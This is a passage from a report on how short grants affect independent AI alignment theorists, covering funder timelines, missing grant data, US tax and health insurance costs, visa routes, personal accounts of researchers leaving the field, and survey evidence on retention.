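The platform's calendar could be a problem for people on short grants. Habryka planned a round every three months, with recommendations two months after the deadline and up to two more months for donors to pay. Someone who just missed a deadline could wait five months for a decision and seven for the money, which is longer than the typical theory grant lasted. The LTFF's median response time was under a month. Donors can shorten the wait by giving trusted people budgets to spend right away, which the next round can repay if other donors like the project. But this helps only applicants whom one of those people already knows or notices.

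Evaluators also have a financial reason to prefer large grants. They receive 2% of the money donors allocate through them, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether it goes to one organization or to 40 theorists at $25,000 each. Assessing the 40 theorists takes far more time. Lightcone Commons acknowledges that many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators who care about this may ignore the incentive. Its first few rounds should show whether they do.

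The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the LTFF in form. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds expects grants to typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. A six-month theory stipend would fall well within those limits. But the fund started with only about $1 million, which is what the LTFF spent in a month in early 2023. That money has to cover AI governance and new organizations as well as technical research, although EA Funds was trying to raise several times more. EA Funds also thinks the field already has many ways to find and train people but too few ways to start organizations, which suggests that lone researchers are not its first priority.

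The new fund has a full-time head, unlike the LTFF, which relied on part-time managers. But the new fund has not yet committed to a response time and has warned that its first few months will be slower. It plans to report its figures every quarter, starting before the end of 2026.

Manifund still offers the open listing described earlier, and Lightcone Commons now draws on applications posted there, so one proposal can reach both sets of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported individuals indirectly. In 2021, for example, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, used it to give $675,000 to the LTFF, which could fund people with no organization. The LTFF's closure ended that route.

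### What is missing from the records

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that its funds recommended between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter them by fund, date, recipient and size. The database includes only grants, so it doesn't show who was refused or who never applied. If theorists made up 6% of the LTFF's grants, for example, it could be that few applied and most succeeded, or that many applied and most failed. Only the second would suggest that the fund favoured other kinds of work.

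It is hard to tell from the public grant records whether short grants select for particular kinds of people. The records do not list people who decided against applying, such as a parent who kept their job rather than seek a six-month stipend, and the entries for those who did apply do not give age, savings or family circumstances.

The records also lack reports on some grants from the period of the 19 theory grants, because 52 recipients of $1.41 million in total asked the fund not to publish them. About 7% of the published entries were for theory. At that rate, about four of the 52 would have been theorists, too few to change the medians much. But people who ask for privacy may differ from the rest, and the LTFF also passed some applicants to private donors who did not have to report anything. The new fund intends to include confidential grants in its published totals, which would at least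 show how many there are.

A grant is also not always someone's whole income. Kosoy's entry suggests she was earning $50,000 a year, but according to its longer write-up, another organization was paying the other half. Most entries have no such write-up, and other recipients may have had savings, part-time work or a second grant. The median of $60,000 a year therefore covers only what the fund paid, and the recipients' median income could be quite different.

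It is also hard to tell from the list whether someone's research ended with their grant. Alex Altair's only entry is $8,000 in February 2023 for his framework of optimization, but he carried on and now runs Dovetail. Others with a single entry could have found a job in alignment, won money elsewhere, lived on savings or given up.

One of the LTFF's managers said in 2023 that the fund, too, had little data on how many recipients of study grants were doing useful work several years later, because it had been making such grants in large numbers for only a few years. The manager believed that recipients often moved into useful work soon after their grants, and said the fund was trying to arrange evaluations with outside groups to check.

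## Tax, health insurance and visa rules for people without an employer

The amounts in the grant records are before tax and insurance. An employer withholds tax from each month's pay, usually offers a health plan, and can often sponsor a visa. A person on a stipend has to arrange all of this alone. How much that costs, and whether it is possible at all, depends on the person's age, family, citizenship and where they live.

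### How the United States taxes a research grant

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) describes a fellowship grant as money that helps a person study or do research. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants*, such a grant is tax-free only if the recipient is working towards a degree, and then only the part spent on tuition, fees and required books and equipment is exempt. An independent researcher who is not a student therefore owes income tax on the whole stipend. With no employer to withhold the tax, they may have to send the IRS estimated payments during the year.

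It is less clear whether they also owe self-employment tax, which funds Social Security (public pensions and disability benefits) and Medicare (public health insurance for older people). The IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* gives a rate of 15.3%, due from anyone with net self-employment earnings of $400 or more. Employees split the equivalent tax equally with their employer, but the self-employed pay all of it, on slightly less than their full earnings. Block, a tax columnist, calculates the tax on $10,000 as $1,413 and advises writers not to pay it on fellowships, arguing that they are not in the business of receiving fellowships.

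The courts look at what the funder gets in return for a grant. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Spiegelman, Marc W. v. Comm* (1994), a geologist had received $27,500 from Columbia University for a one-year postdoctoral fellowship. He chose his own subject, had no supervisor or office hours, and owed Columbia neither teaching nor rights to his results. The IRS wanted self-employment tax on the money, but the court refused because the fellowship did not pay him for services. It relied partly on an earlier case, in which a court found that the Guggenheim Foundation gave scholars money for their own projects rather than hiring them to carry out the foundation's.

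Twenty years later, the same court reached the opposite result for a biophysics student in *T.C. Summary Opinion 2014-39*. His father's company had paid him $35,700 for laboratory work on heart disease, from a federal grant it had won. He argued that the work was ordinary graduate research, but the court held that he had worked as an independent contractor on the company's project, so he owed self-employment tax on the full amount. The decision is not a precedent, but it shows that calling a payment a research grant is not enough to avoid that tax.

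A typical grant for alignment theory looks closer to the geologist's, since the applicant proposes the problem and publishes the results for anyone to read. One LTFF grantee in Brazil had a tax lawyer read the fund's agreement. The lawyer concluded that the grantee had to spend the money on the research but was not being paid for any service to the fund, which made the grant exempt from income tax under Brazilian law. It would not be exempt from income tax in the United States, but the lack of any service to the fund would help a grantee argue against self-employment tax.

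The argument may be weaker for experienced researchers. In the later case, the court described the geologist's fellowship as primarily furthering his own education and training, which is harder to say of someone in their sixth year of grants. An agreement that lists deliverables, or gives the funder rights to the results, would also make the money look more like pay. In an older ruling that the U.S. Tax Court discussed, the IRS treated a researcher as self-employed even though nobody directed the work, and the foundation paying for it had kept the patent rights.

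Grantees have handled the tax on their grants in different ways. One American who lived on yearly research grants reported the money as self-employment income and found this considerably worse than receiving the same sum as a salary. Someone who successfully claims fellowship treatment pays less tax now, but the stipend doesn't count towards a Social Security pension.

### What a $60,000 stipend leaves

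An example shows what this uncertainty can cost. A single researcher has a $60,000 stipend in 2026, no other income and no state income tax. They buy health insurance on an Affordable Care Act marketplace, where people without employer cover can compare plans.

If the stipend is a fellowship grant not subject to self-employment tax, the recipient owes only income tax. The IRS (2025) set the 2026 standard deduction for a single person at $16,100, which leaves $43,900 of taxable income. The first $12,400 is taxed at 10% and the remaining $31,500 at 12%, for a total of $5,020.

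The health plan costs slightly more than the tax. The government expects people to put a share of their income towards a mid-priced "benchmark" plan, and pays the rest through a tax credit. *Rev. Proc. 2025-25* (IRS, 2025) sets the 2026 share at 9.96% for people with incomes between three and four times the federal poverty line, which comes to $5,976 on an income of $60,000. A young person's benchmark plan in a cheap area might cost less than this, in which case they pay the full price and get no credit.

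If the stipend counts as self-employment income, the researcher first owes

$60,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153 ≈ $8,478

in self-employment tax. They can deduct half of that, the health premiums they pay, and part of their business income, which brings income tax down to about $3,075. The deductions also lower the income used to set their share of the premium. The premium p and the income therefore depend on each other:

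p = 0.0996 × ($60,000 − $4,239 − p), so p ≈ $5,051.

| | Fellowship grant | Self-employment income |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Self-employment tax | $0 | $8,478 |
| Federal income tax | $5,020 | $3,075 |
| Benchmark health plan | $5,976 | $5,051 |
| Left over | $49,004 | $43,396 |

The legal classification is worth about $5,600 a year, or more than a month's living costs.

An employee pays 7.65% of their salary in Social Security and Medicare taxes, plus income tax. If the employer covers the whole health premium, a salary of about $58,300 leaves them as much as the fellowship grant, and about $51,300 leaves them as much as the self-employment income. If the employer also pays 4% of salary into a pension, the equivalent salaries are about $55,500 and $48,900.

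So a self-employed researcher needs a stipend about 17% above a salary just to cover payroll tax and a health plan. Oliver Habryka's figure of 20% to 40% leaves some room for other benefits that employers provide, such as pension contributions, disability insurance and paid leave, but not much at the lower end. Employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment insurance, but grantees normally can't when their grant runs out, and they generally can't buy this cover themselves.

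The fellowship recipient in the example would also have to pay some medical bills that the plan doesn't cover. CSG Actuarial's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* puts the average marketplace deductible, the amount a patient pays before most cover begins, at $3,786 in 2026. If the recipient needed an operation, they could be left with closer to $45,000 than $49,000 that year.

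### Health insurance since the enhanced subsidies ended

Congress made the marketplace subsidies more generous during the COVID-19 pandemic but let the increase expire after 2025, and had not restored it as of the start of November 2026. *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, lists higher payments among the changes for people enrolling for 2027.

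People earning more than four times the poverty line lost the most. The enhanced subsidies had capped their cost for a benchmark plan at 8.5% of income, or $7,650 on the $90,000 that Wentworth expected to make in 2021. A single researcher earning $90,000 now pays the full price. Benchmark premiums will have risen by an average of 42% between 2025 and 2027, according to KFF figures in The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026).

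Below the cut-off, the credits cover most of the price rises. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) raises the expected share of income to 10.22% for 2027, so the researcher on $60,000 would pay up to $6,132, only $156 more than in 2026. The cut-off for a single person in 2027 is $63,840, twice the figure Gaba gives for 200% of the poverty line in *What to Expect from TrumpCare 2.0 (Part 2)*. A stipend of $65,000 can leave an older researcher with less money than a stipend of $60,000, because the credit disappears above the cut-off and insurers charge older people more.

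Short grants make this system riskier to use because people enroll around the turn of the year and have to estimate their income for the year ahead. Suppose a researcher has a six-month stipend of $30,000 and doesn't know whether it will be renewed. Under the 2027 table, their share of a benchmark plan would be about $1,855. If a renewal brings their income to $60,000, their share rises to $6,132, and they may have to pay back about $4,280 in credits. They can avoid most of that bill by reporting the renewal promptly. But Gaba warns that repayment is no longer capped, so a late supplement that pushes someone over the cut-off could cost them the whole year's credit.

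Lump sums cause a similar problem. One grantee received 26 months of pay in one calendar year. They avoided a very large tax bill by using accrual accounting, which counts business income when it is earned instead of when it arrives. A grantee who didn't know about this could lose their health subsidy in one year and appear to have no income in the next.

People with children may do better than the single researcher, at least on premiums. The poverty line for a family of four is $33,000, so a family living on one $60,000 stipend would pay about 5.9% of it, or $3,500, for a benchmark plan. This helps only if the stipend is most of the family's income. If a partner earns well and has no family health plan at work, their combined income may be too high for the credit.

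The cheapest options are outside the marketplace. Americans under 26 can usually stay on a parent's plan, and a married researcher may be able to join a spouse's. A person whose only income is one of the LTFF's $8,000 grants falls below the poverty line and normally gets no marketplace credit. Most states would cover them through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, but some still exclude many adults without children.

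Early enrollment figures suggest that the price rises are causing people to drop ACA coverage. Insurance Business' *ACA premiums are rising again in 2027* reports KFF data showing that sign-ups fell 44% among people just above the subsidy cut-off. Adults aged 18 to 34 accounted for 46% of the total drop. A 30-year-old on a $70,000 stipend belongs to both groups, but nobody has counted independent researchers separately, and some of those who left may have found cover elsewhere.

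From 2027, marketplace credits will also be limited to US citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups, according to The Pulse of NH. A researcher on a temporary visa will have to pay full price even if their stipend is well below the income cut-off.

In countries with public health cover, researchers can still see a doctor when a grant ends. A resident of Britain or Canada can spend six months between grants without paying a premium. New arrivals in Britain usually pay a health surcharge for the whole length of their visa when they apply. For one AI safety fellow on Manifund, the surcharge was $2,150, less than half of what the American in the example pays for a single year. Self-employed researchers in Britain still have to provide their own pension and sick pay.

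### American visas

An American theorist can accept a six-month grant and start the next day, but a foreigner who wants to do the same work in Berkeley needs permission to live there. For most American work visas, an employer has to apply first. The table shows the main routes at the end of 2025. Fees and quotas change often, but the need for an employer has changed much less.

| Route | Employer or host? | Is a grant of a year or less enough? |
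|---|---|---|
| H-1B, for skilled jobs | A US employer must apply | No, because a grant is not a job |
| O-1, for extraordinary ability | A US employer or agent must apply | Sometimes, if it supports a credible plan of work |
| J-1, for visiting research scholars | A host and an approved sponsor | Yes, if the host accepts the funding |
| Self-petitioned green card | Neither | No grant needed, but one can serve as evidence |

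The H-1B is the worst fit for an independent researcher. An employer must file the petition, offer a job that normally requires a degree in a particular field, and pay at least the going wage. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with new petitions for workers outside the country. The order was set to last twelve months, with the option of extending it. A small alignment group is unlikely to spend that much on one application, since it is more than many theorists' yearly stipends.

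The O-1 is more flexible because an agent can file for someone who works for several clients or for themselves. The applicant must show that they are among the few at the top of their field, with evidence such as awards, published articles, press coverage or work judging others. A theorist whose best results are forum posts may find this difficult, even if the posts are excellent. A mathematician who turned to alignment after a successful academic career has a much better chance.

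A university can host a J-1 research scholar who brings outside funding and isn't on its payroll, for anything from a few weeks to several years. This makes the J-1 the best match for a short grant, but the researcher must first persuade a university to host them. Some J-1 holders must later go home for two years before they can take up certain other visas or a green card, and a research scholar who finishes the programme must generally wait two years before starting another.

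Two green card categories let people apply for themselves, without a job offer. One is for people with extraordinary ability, and the other is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability whose work is in the national interest. An LTFF grant could help show that others value the research, though its length would matter less than the applicant's record. But a green card often takes longer to arrive than a six-month grant lasts, and applicants born in India or China can wait years even after approval. The route is more useful to a researcher who already lives in the United States than to one who has just received a first grant abroad.

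Foreign visitors who are not US residents for tax purposes owe no US tax on a grant from a source outside the US, according to the University of Oregon's *Scholarship, Fellowships & Grants*.

### British visas and a Canadian's choice

Britain has more routes for people without an employer. One is the Global Talent visa, for leaders and promising newcomers in research, technology and the arts. It lets holders be self-employed and can lead to permanent residence. Most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society for scientists.

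Researchers with a large grant can use a faster version of the Global Talent visa. When it opened in 2020, it required a grant of at least £30,000 over at least two years, from a funder on an official list. The typical theory grant lasts six months, which would have been too short, and with a median of $24,000, these grants would usually have been too small as well. The faster route also requires a job or a hosting agreement at an approved research organization, so a shorter minimum would not be enough to open it to independents. The ordinary Global Talent route has no minimum grant, but the applicant must convince expert reviewers, as with the American O-1.

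The High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates of top-ranked universities outside Britain. It lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate, and requires neither a job nor a grant. The Youth Mobility visa is similar, but depends on nationality and age instead of education. It allows self-employment if the person has no staff and little equipment, which suits theoretical work. A person on either visa can live on a series of six-month grants, but neither visa leads directly to permanent residence.

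One independent alignment researcher from Canada ran into most of these limits while looking for somewhere to settle for several years. He had easier access than most people to the United States and Britain, but the special US visas for Canadians required a job. He could have lived in London for two years without a job, though he saw this as a gamble because he might then have to leave. Someone privately suggested that he approach a university, and he wondered whether one would sign his visa papers for as long as his independent funding lasted.

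The suggestion was good. A J-1 would have let an American university host him on his own money, if one had been willing to supervise an outsider's programme. In Britain he could have used his years on a Youth Mobility visa to build a case for a Global Talent visa. Canadians can now extend the Youth Mobility visa to three years, which makes this slightly less risky, but it still favours people who expect quick recognition. Someone working on a problem like Altair's, with a first paper planned for the end of the third year, would have little to show the reviewers when the visa expired.

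He also said he was completely happy to stay in Canada and work with colleagues remotely. In that case he would probably have moved to a Canadian city with a couple of other researchers. Staying may be the sensible choice for a theorist, who needs no laboratory.

A master's student in theoretical computer science in Britain had fewer choices. The student wanted to spend a year or two on independent research and further study, but thought the visa rules made that impractical. A software engineering job could have provided sponsorship, but the student thought it would waste more years. The other options were a doctorate at the same university or the Graduate visa, which lets former students stay without a job. People can hold that visa only once, and the student had wanted to save it for after a doctorate. The student later came round to using it first, then doing the doctorate and finding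 a job with sponsorship before the doctorate ended. The Graduate visa would allow time for some independent research, but the student would then need a university or an employer again.

### A fellowship that was not a job

A fellowship at a large AI company doesn't always come with visa sponsorship. A machine learning researcher, called L in a Manifund request, had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and EMNLP. Anthropic offered L a paid AI safety fellowship, but it did not count as employment, so the company could not sponsor L's visa to work in Britain.

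L asked for $4,000 to cover $440 for the application, $95 for an appointment, $1,315 for processing and the $2,150 health surcharge. The request described this as a high-leverage grant because Anthropic was already paying for L's time. That seems right if L needed only the $4,000 to take up a funded place.

But money solves this problem only for people who qualify for a visa without a sponsor. L's publications may well have helped L qualify. An unpublished mathematician offered the same fellowship could have had the $4,000 and still been unable to go. The case also shows that the difficulty comes from how a funder classifies the arrangement rather than from working alone. Anthropic could probably have avoided it by hiring L, but would then have taken on an employer's obligations.

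### When the money cannot reach the researcher

Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications from anywhere but warns that sending money to some countries, particularly Russia and India, is close to impossible. The platform will probably be unable to make a grant to anyone living in either.

This is a large loss in India's case, because the country trains a great many mathematicians and programmers, and a modest dollar stipend would buy a lot there. A theorist in Bangalore may have to emigrate before a funder like this can pay them, which would mean facing the visa problems described above. The warning is based on one platform's experience, and other funders may have found ways to pay people in India. The problem depends on where a researcher lives, so an Indian researcher living in Britain can apply like anyone else there.

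Nobody can tell from grant records how many people these rules exclude, because the records leave out proposals that a funder liked but couldn't pay for.

### What the usual remedies fix

Independent researchers use three kinds of organization to do some of what an employer would do. Each solves a different problem but leaves the researcher with less money or freedom.

Fiscal sponsors give individuals access to donors who can fund only charities. Lightcone Commons checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provides the sponsorship itself. Other sponsors, including small institutes for scholars without a university, take a percentage of each grant. An 8% fee on a $60,000 grant, for example, leaves $55,200 before tax. The researcher still has to buy health insurance and has no employer to apply for a visa on their behalf. A sponsor also cannot get money into a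 country where banks will not send it.

Host institutions help most with visas. A university can bring in a J-1 visitor or provide the hosting agreement that Britain's faster Global Talent route requires, without creating a salaried post. It may also offer colleagues and a library. But it has no duty to support the visitor once the grant ends, and it may want the work to fit a professor's interests, which would leave the visitor with less of the freedom that Wentworth valued. Newcomers with no academic contacts would gain most from a host, but they are also the least likely to find one.

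An employer of record is a company that formally employs someone for another organization. It runs the payroll, withholds tax and can provide a health plan. In the United States, the researcher also becomes eligible for unemployment insurance if they have worked long enough. But the arrangement is expensive. Suppose a funder has $60,000 a year for one person, the employer of record charges $6,000, and a health plan costs another $6,000. After the employer's share of payroll tax, about $44,600 remains for salary, and the researcher takes home roughly $38,000. That is over $5,000 less than they would have kept as a self-employed person with a marketplace plan.

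For someone with children or a chronic illness, the security might be worth the $5,000, though it lasts only as long as the grant, because the employer of record will normally end the contract when the funder stops paying. Some employers of record sponsor visas, but immigration authorities generally want a genuine job under the sponsor's control, which is hard to show for a researcher who works unsupervised.

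## What researchers and surveys say about who stays and who leaves

Whether someone can live on short grants depends partly on their savings, family and contacts, which grant records leave out. Several researchers have written publicly about these circumstances, but each describes only their own career, and few worked mainly on mathematical theory.

### Nine months of funding in four years

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is one of the fullest accounts of an exit. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima in southern Japan. He started alignment research in 2016 as a research student and later supported himself with part-time work. Between January 2019 and January 2020 he had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for periods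 without a grant. The LTFF and another small funder then turned him down. He knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. He announced in March 2020 that he was leaving.

Möhn blamed himself rather than the funders. His results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding him, and he had not got to know people who could vouch for him to the LTFF. He thought he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, and months of self-study had not closed the gap. By his account, the trial worked as the fund's managers would have wanted, because a funder tried someone out, saw mediocre results and stopped.

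Möhn's later notes fit Adam Shimi's complaint that project grants leave no time to learn. Two weeks after the announcement, Möhn wrote that his biggest mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying the basics. By December 2020 he was less sure, and thought projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, perhaps programming language theory, which already interested him. He made most of these choices before he had any grant, so short funding did not cause them, though nine months gave him little time to recover.

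Most of his work was software and machine learning experiments. He could tell when software worked, but he was full of doubt about whether his research was useful, a problem that is probably worse for theorists. Getting more feedback would have taken more time and more contacts, and he needed funding for both.

Möhn seems to have come back to help run other people's projects, which is close to what he had said he would enjoy. He coordinated applications for a research camp the following winter, and the author profile on *I'm leaving AI alignment* now refers to projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor.

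Wentworth did much better than Möhn. He left his job at about the time Möhn's funding began, and got his first grant about a year later. According to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he had written a fair amount on LessWrong and worked on some agency problems before he quit. He never went to graduate school, but says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He did not explain how he paid for the year without a grant, although a data scientist can usually save some money. He and Möhn differed in education, subject, location and contacts, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered most.

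### People who never went full-time

In May 2023 Nicholas Kross explained why he was still doing alignment research only in his spare time. He had a computer science degree with a minor in mathematics, and a full-time programming job that left him too tired to write carefully in the evenings. To win a grant, he would have to publish evidence of his ability. But he was most interested in Wentworth's ideas about abstraction, and he worried that anything good he wrote about them could also help companies build more powerful AI. He also thought his greatest strengths, such as learning quickly and coming up with ideas, were hard to demonstrate.

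This fits the prediction that grants favour work that is easy to explain, and suggests that the effect can begin before anyone applies. A funder cannot tell an applicant who is holding back good ideas from one who has none. But Kross may have overestimated the barrier. The guest manager who described the LTFF's six-month trials did so in a reply to him, and encouraged him to apply. Kross was also about to start the online part of Wentworth's course at MATS, and hoped to be full-time within a year or two.

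In the same discussion, a married parent of two called grants of 6 to 12 months far too insecure, and advised people with few obligations to keep it that way. Another software engineer planned to try for a job or an LTFF grant, with a government-funded PhD as the fallback. Grant records miss people like these, but a couple of comments can't show how many there are.

### People who left without a refusal

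JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, and later decided to shut it down. After the announcement, several people told Hepburn about their own experiences with funders. Some had won funding more than once but disliked the process so much that they did not reapply, and left their project or the field. Hepburn had reached a similar point while waiting for one last funding decision, and would not have continued beyond that grant even if it had been approved.

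This is the best support so far for Ryan Carey's view that insecurity drives out people whom funders would have kept, but it is weak because Hepburn did not assess how good their research was or whether they were theorists. These people also seem to have left because of how funders treated applicants, which a fund could improve without making its grants longer.

Hepburn minded missed deadlines more than long waits. An 85-day wait is easier to bear when the funder promised an answer within 90 days than a 35-day wait when it promised one within 30. Published averages did not help, because someone who has waited longer than the median can't tell whether anything has gone wrong. Hepburn wanted fixed rounds with decision dates that funders could easily meet. Someone from the fund replied that rounds would delay many of its most valuable grants, which needed very quick answers.

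Refused renewals were especially painful. Hepburn knew someone who had worked for a year on a grant, applied for a second year and was refused. To Hepburn, this felt like being fired without severance pay by a manager they had never met.

A more recent exit had less to do with grants, and it isn't clear that longer ones would have helped. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written in August 2026, describes a summer residency at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area. One resident arrived with good connections and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some existing AI safety work. Workload did not seem to fully explain the burnout. The resident already found it hard to keep work and personal life apart,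 and colleagues, housemates and friends were all talking about AI.

When the LTFF closed that month, some applicants were still waiting for decisions. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers reserved about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. They continued to consider pending applications and passed them to Lightcone Commons if the applicant had agreed. Someone waiting for a renewal could therefore still be funded, but perhaps by evaluators who did not know their work.

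### Savings, age and contacts

A researcher needs enough money to live on between grants. At Möhn's $5,000 a month, the seven months that someone might wait for money from Lightcone Commons would cost $35,000, more than the median theory grant of $24,000. A person without such savings needs a partner's or parent's income, part-time work, or somewhere very cheap to live. For some people, citizenship matters as much, because it determines where they can live without an employer.

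Building up savings also takes time. Kross had spent what he called an embarrassingly long time trying to become rich enough to fund himself. None of these writers mentions living on a partner's income. Few people may do so, or they may prefer not to publish it.

Fallback plans can also fail. One anonymous person in the wider effective altruism movement, which many of these funders belong to, had planned to rely on family support or return to working with children if a new career went badly. The new career did go badly, and neither option worked out, so the person had to choose among worse-paid jobs with longer hours.

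Age matters partly because younger people have less to lose. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that the movement had mostly recruited undergraduates, who had no other career to leave and were "willing to work for peanuts". He thought this hurt alignment because much of the research benefits from a broad technical background, which takes years to build. His own work had drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. If he was right, the conditions that made it easy for undergraduates to join also kept out some of the people best prepared for deep work.

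Wentworth thought conditions had improved by then, since a postgraduate or adjunct professor could probably earn more from alignment grants than from a university. Money may not be the main reason the field is young. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that AI researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research, so young people might be overrepresented even if every grant lasted five years.

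Mid-career people usually have more to give up, such as a secure job, a professional reputation, and a city that suits their spouse and children. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* argues that grants and introductions are not enough for them without a job that uses what they know. A mathematician who can work alone has less need for such a job, but still has to give up the salary.

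Contacts help people get funding and can help even when the work is hard to explain, as with Vanessa Kosoy's grant. Möhn lived far from the main research centres and missed the best chances to meet people at summer schools and conferences. Hepburn noticed that people in Berkeley sometimes had very different experiences of funding from people elsewhere. The closure may not change this much. One reader of the announcement expected much of the LTFF's remaining money to go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it, and thought this inevitable in such a small field.

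But contacts do not guarantee that someone will stay, as the well-connected resident's departure shows. Newcomers can also acquire them. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 24 credited the programme with professional connections, 21 with a reference from their mentor, and 32 with improving their skills.

### What surveys have measured

Three surveys and one set of career profiles provide numbers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of alignment researchers by AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment. Spencer Greenberg, who runs a self-improvement website, described another to Luisa Rodriguez (2026) on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The third is the MATS alumni survey. Christopher Clay collected the career profiles by hand from nine AI safety and governance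 fellowships.

| Source | Date | Sample | Response rate | Independents or theorists shown separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Early 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Unknown, because the call was open to anyone | No |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | 60 to 110 people, depending on the question, in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes | Not given | No |
| MATS | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni | Not given | No |
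| Clay | By August 2026 | 647 participants and alumni | Not a survey | No |

Most respondents to the AE Studio survey were under 30, 84% were male, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. The headline results don't cover savings, a partner's income or months of runway, so they can't directly show whether short grants favour people with money.

AE Studio recruited the alignment researchers by posting *Survey for alignment researchers!* on LessWrong and offering to donate to charity for each response, which may have favoured young people who read the forum. But the company also used a similar open call to survey about 250 effective altruists outside technical alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of them were over 30 and 65% had been involved for two years or more. Online recruitment alone is therefore unlikely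 to explain why the alignment group was so young.

The large share of newcomers could come from people leaving quickly, from growth, or both. If a field grows by a factor g and keeps a share s of its members each year, the proportion who have been there for at least two years is s²/g². If that proportion is 40%, the field could be growing by 58% a year with nobody leaving, or by 30% a year with 18% of its members leaving annually. Without separate figures for growth and exits, the survey can't show which is closer to the truth.

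Researchers might also need an unusual appetite for risk to live on short grants. In the AE Studio survey, fewer than 15% of respondents had a strongly risk-taking temperament. Berg and colleagues suggest that such caution could stop people from doing bold work. But many respondents had employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, so the figure doesn't show whether independents are keener on risk than the rest.

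Deep work also seems to require patience. More than 70% of the respondents showed very little preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Those with a stronger preference for the early reward, however, were slightly more favourable to theory. The correlation was only 0.19, which explains less than 4% of the variation, and it concerns people's opinion of theory, not whether they work on it.

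Greenberg's survey is more useful on strain. Of respondents, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because their work was psychologically difficult, and 59% had experienced burnout. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. With 60 to 110 answers, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 9 to 13 percentage points even if the sample were random. It was not, and people who find the work stressful may have been more inclined to answer. In a much larger survey of postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns, so the strain may not be unique to this field.

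Among the fellows Clay profiled in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 11.1% went on to another fellowship, but only 6.9% of those from MATS did. The others did not necessarily find permanent jobs, because some may have gone on to live on grants.

In August 2026, Bene compared AI safety with early academic careers and found no real census that separates people in stable jobs from those on grants, on fellowships or out of work. Bene did find one small MATS follow-up that counted independents. Five months after an extension to the programme, about 6 of the 18 participants were doing independent research, 4 were in PhD programmes, 3 worked for established organizations and 3 were unemployed. Independent work was a common next step for this group, but 18 people are too few to show who stays in it.

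### The people nobody hears from

The MATS alumni survey is vulnerable to survivorship bias, the error of judging a path only by those who completed it. Of the 20 respondents whose latest cohort was among the three oldest covered, 18 had received funding after the programme, compared with 7 of the 33 in the two newest. Alumni of the older cohorts had more time to win grants, but those who won none may also have left the field and not answered the survey. MATS warns that its respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni.

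The bias can make researchers with savings seem more talented than they are. Suppose 100 equally good researchers start on yearly grants, and half of them have enough savings to survive a gap in funding. At each renewal, each researcher has a 30% chance of a gap, and those without savings leave if they have one. After three renewals, all 50 researchers with savings remain, but only about 17 of the others do (50 × 0.7³), so three-quarters of those remaining have savings. A funder who looked only at who stayed might wrongly conclude that the yearly grants had weeded out 33 weak researchers.

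Published accounts can make the path look better than it is. Wentworth called his work an awesome job and gave sensible advice, but people who followed similar advice without success are less likely to write a guide. Accounts of leaving can also be too favourable, because anyone who may need the same funders again has a reason to keep quiet about a bad experience. Möhn stressed that people had treated him well. At least one person who contacted Hepburn had drafted a post about a bad experience but did not feel comfortable publishing it.

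Other accounts make the path look worse. Hepburn acknowledged hearing about far more bad experiences after announcing the closure of AI Safety Support, but people whose grants went smoothly had little reason to get in touch. A researcher who uses two grants to get a good job in alignment may never write about leaving independent work, because leaving does not feel like a failure. Counting that person as a loss would make short grants look more harmful than they are.

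Programmes can also record someone as a success too early. The resident who burned out could have been counted as a successful recruit before going back to a more conventional career. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* warns that such counts can hide people who leave within six months. A theorist who wins a first grant and posts a promising agenda could also be counted too early. A public list would still show the grant years after the theorist had returned to programming.

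## What has been produced on short grants

Much of the work funded by short grants is public, so anyone can look up when a theorist received money, what they posted afterwards and whether it contains a proof. This makes the research easier to examine than the reasons people stay or leave, although only a few theorists have a public record long enough to study.

### How to judge depth from outside

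Someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask how long a piece of theoretical work took to produce a result that others could check, whether that result has a proof, how much earlier work it builds on, and whether anyone else uses it.

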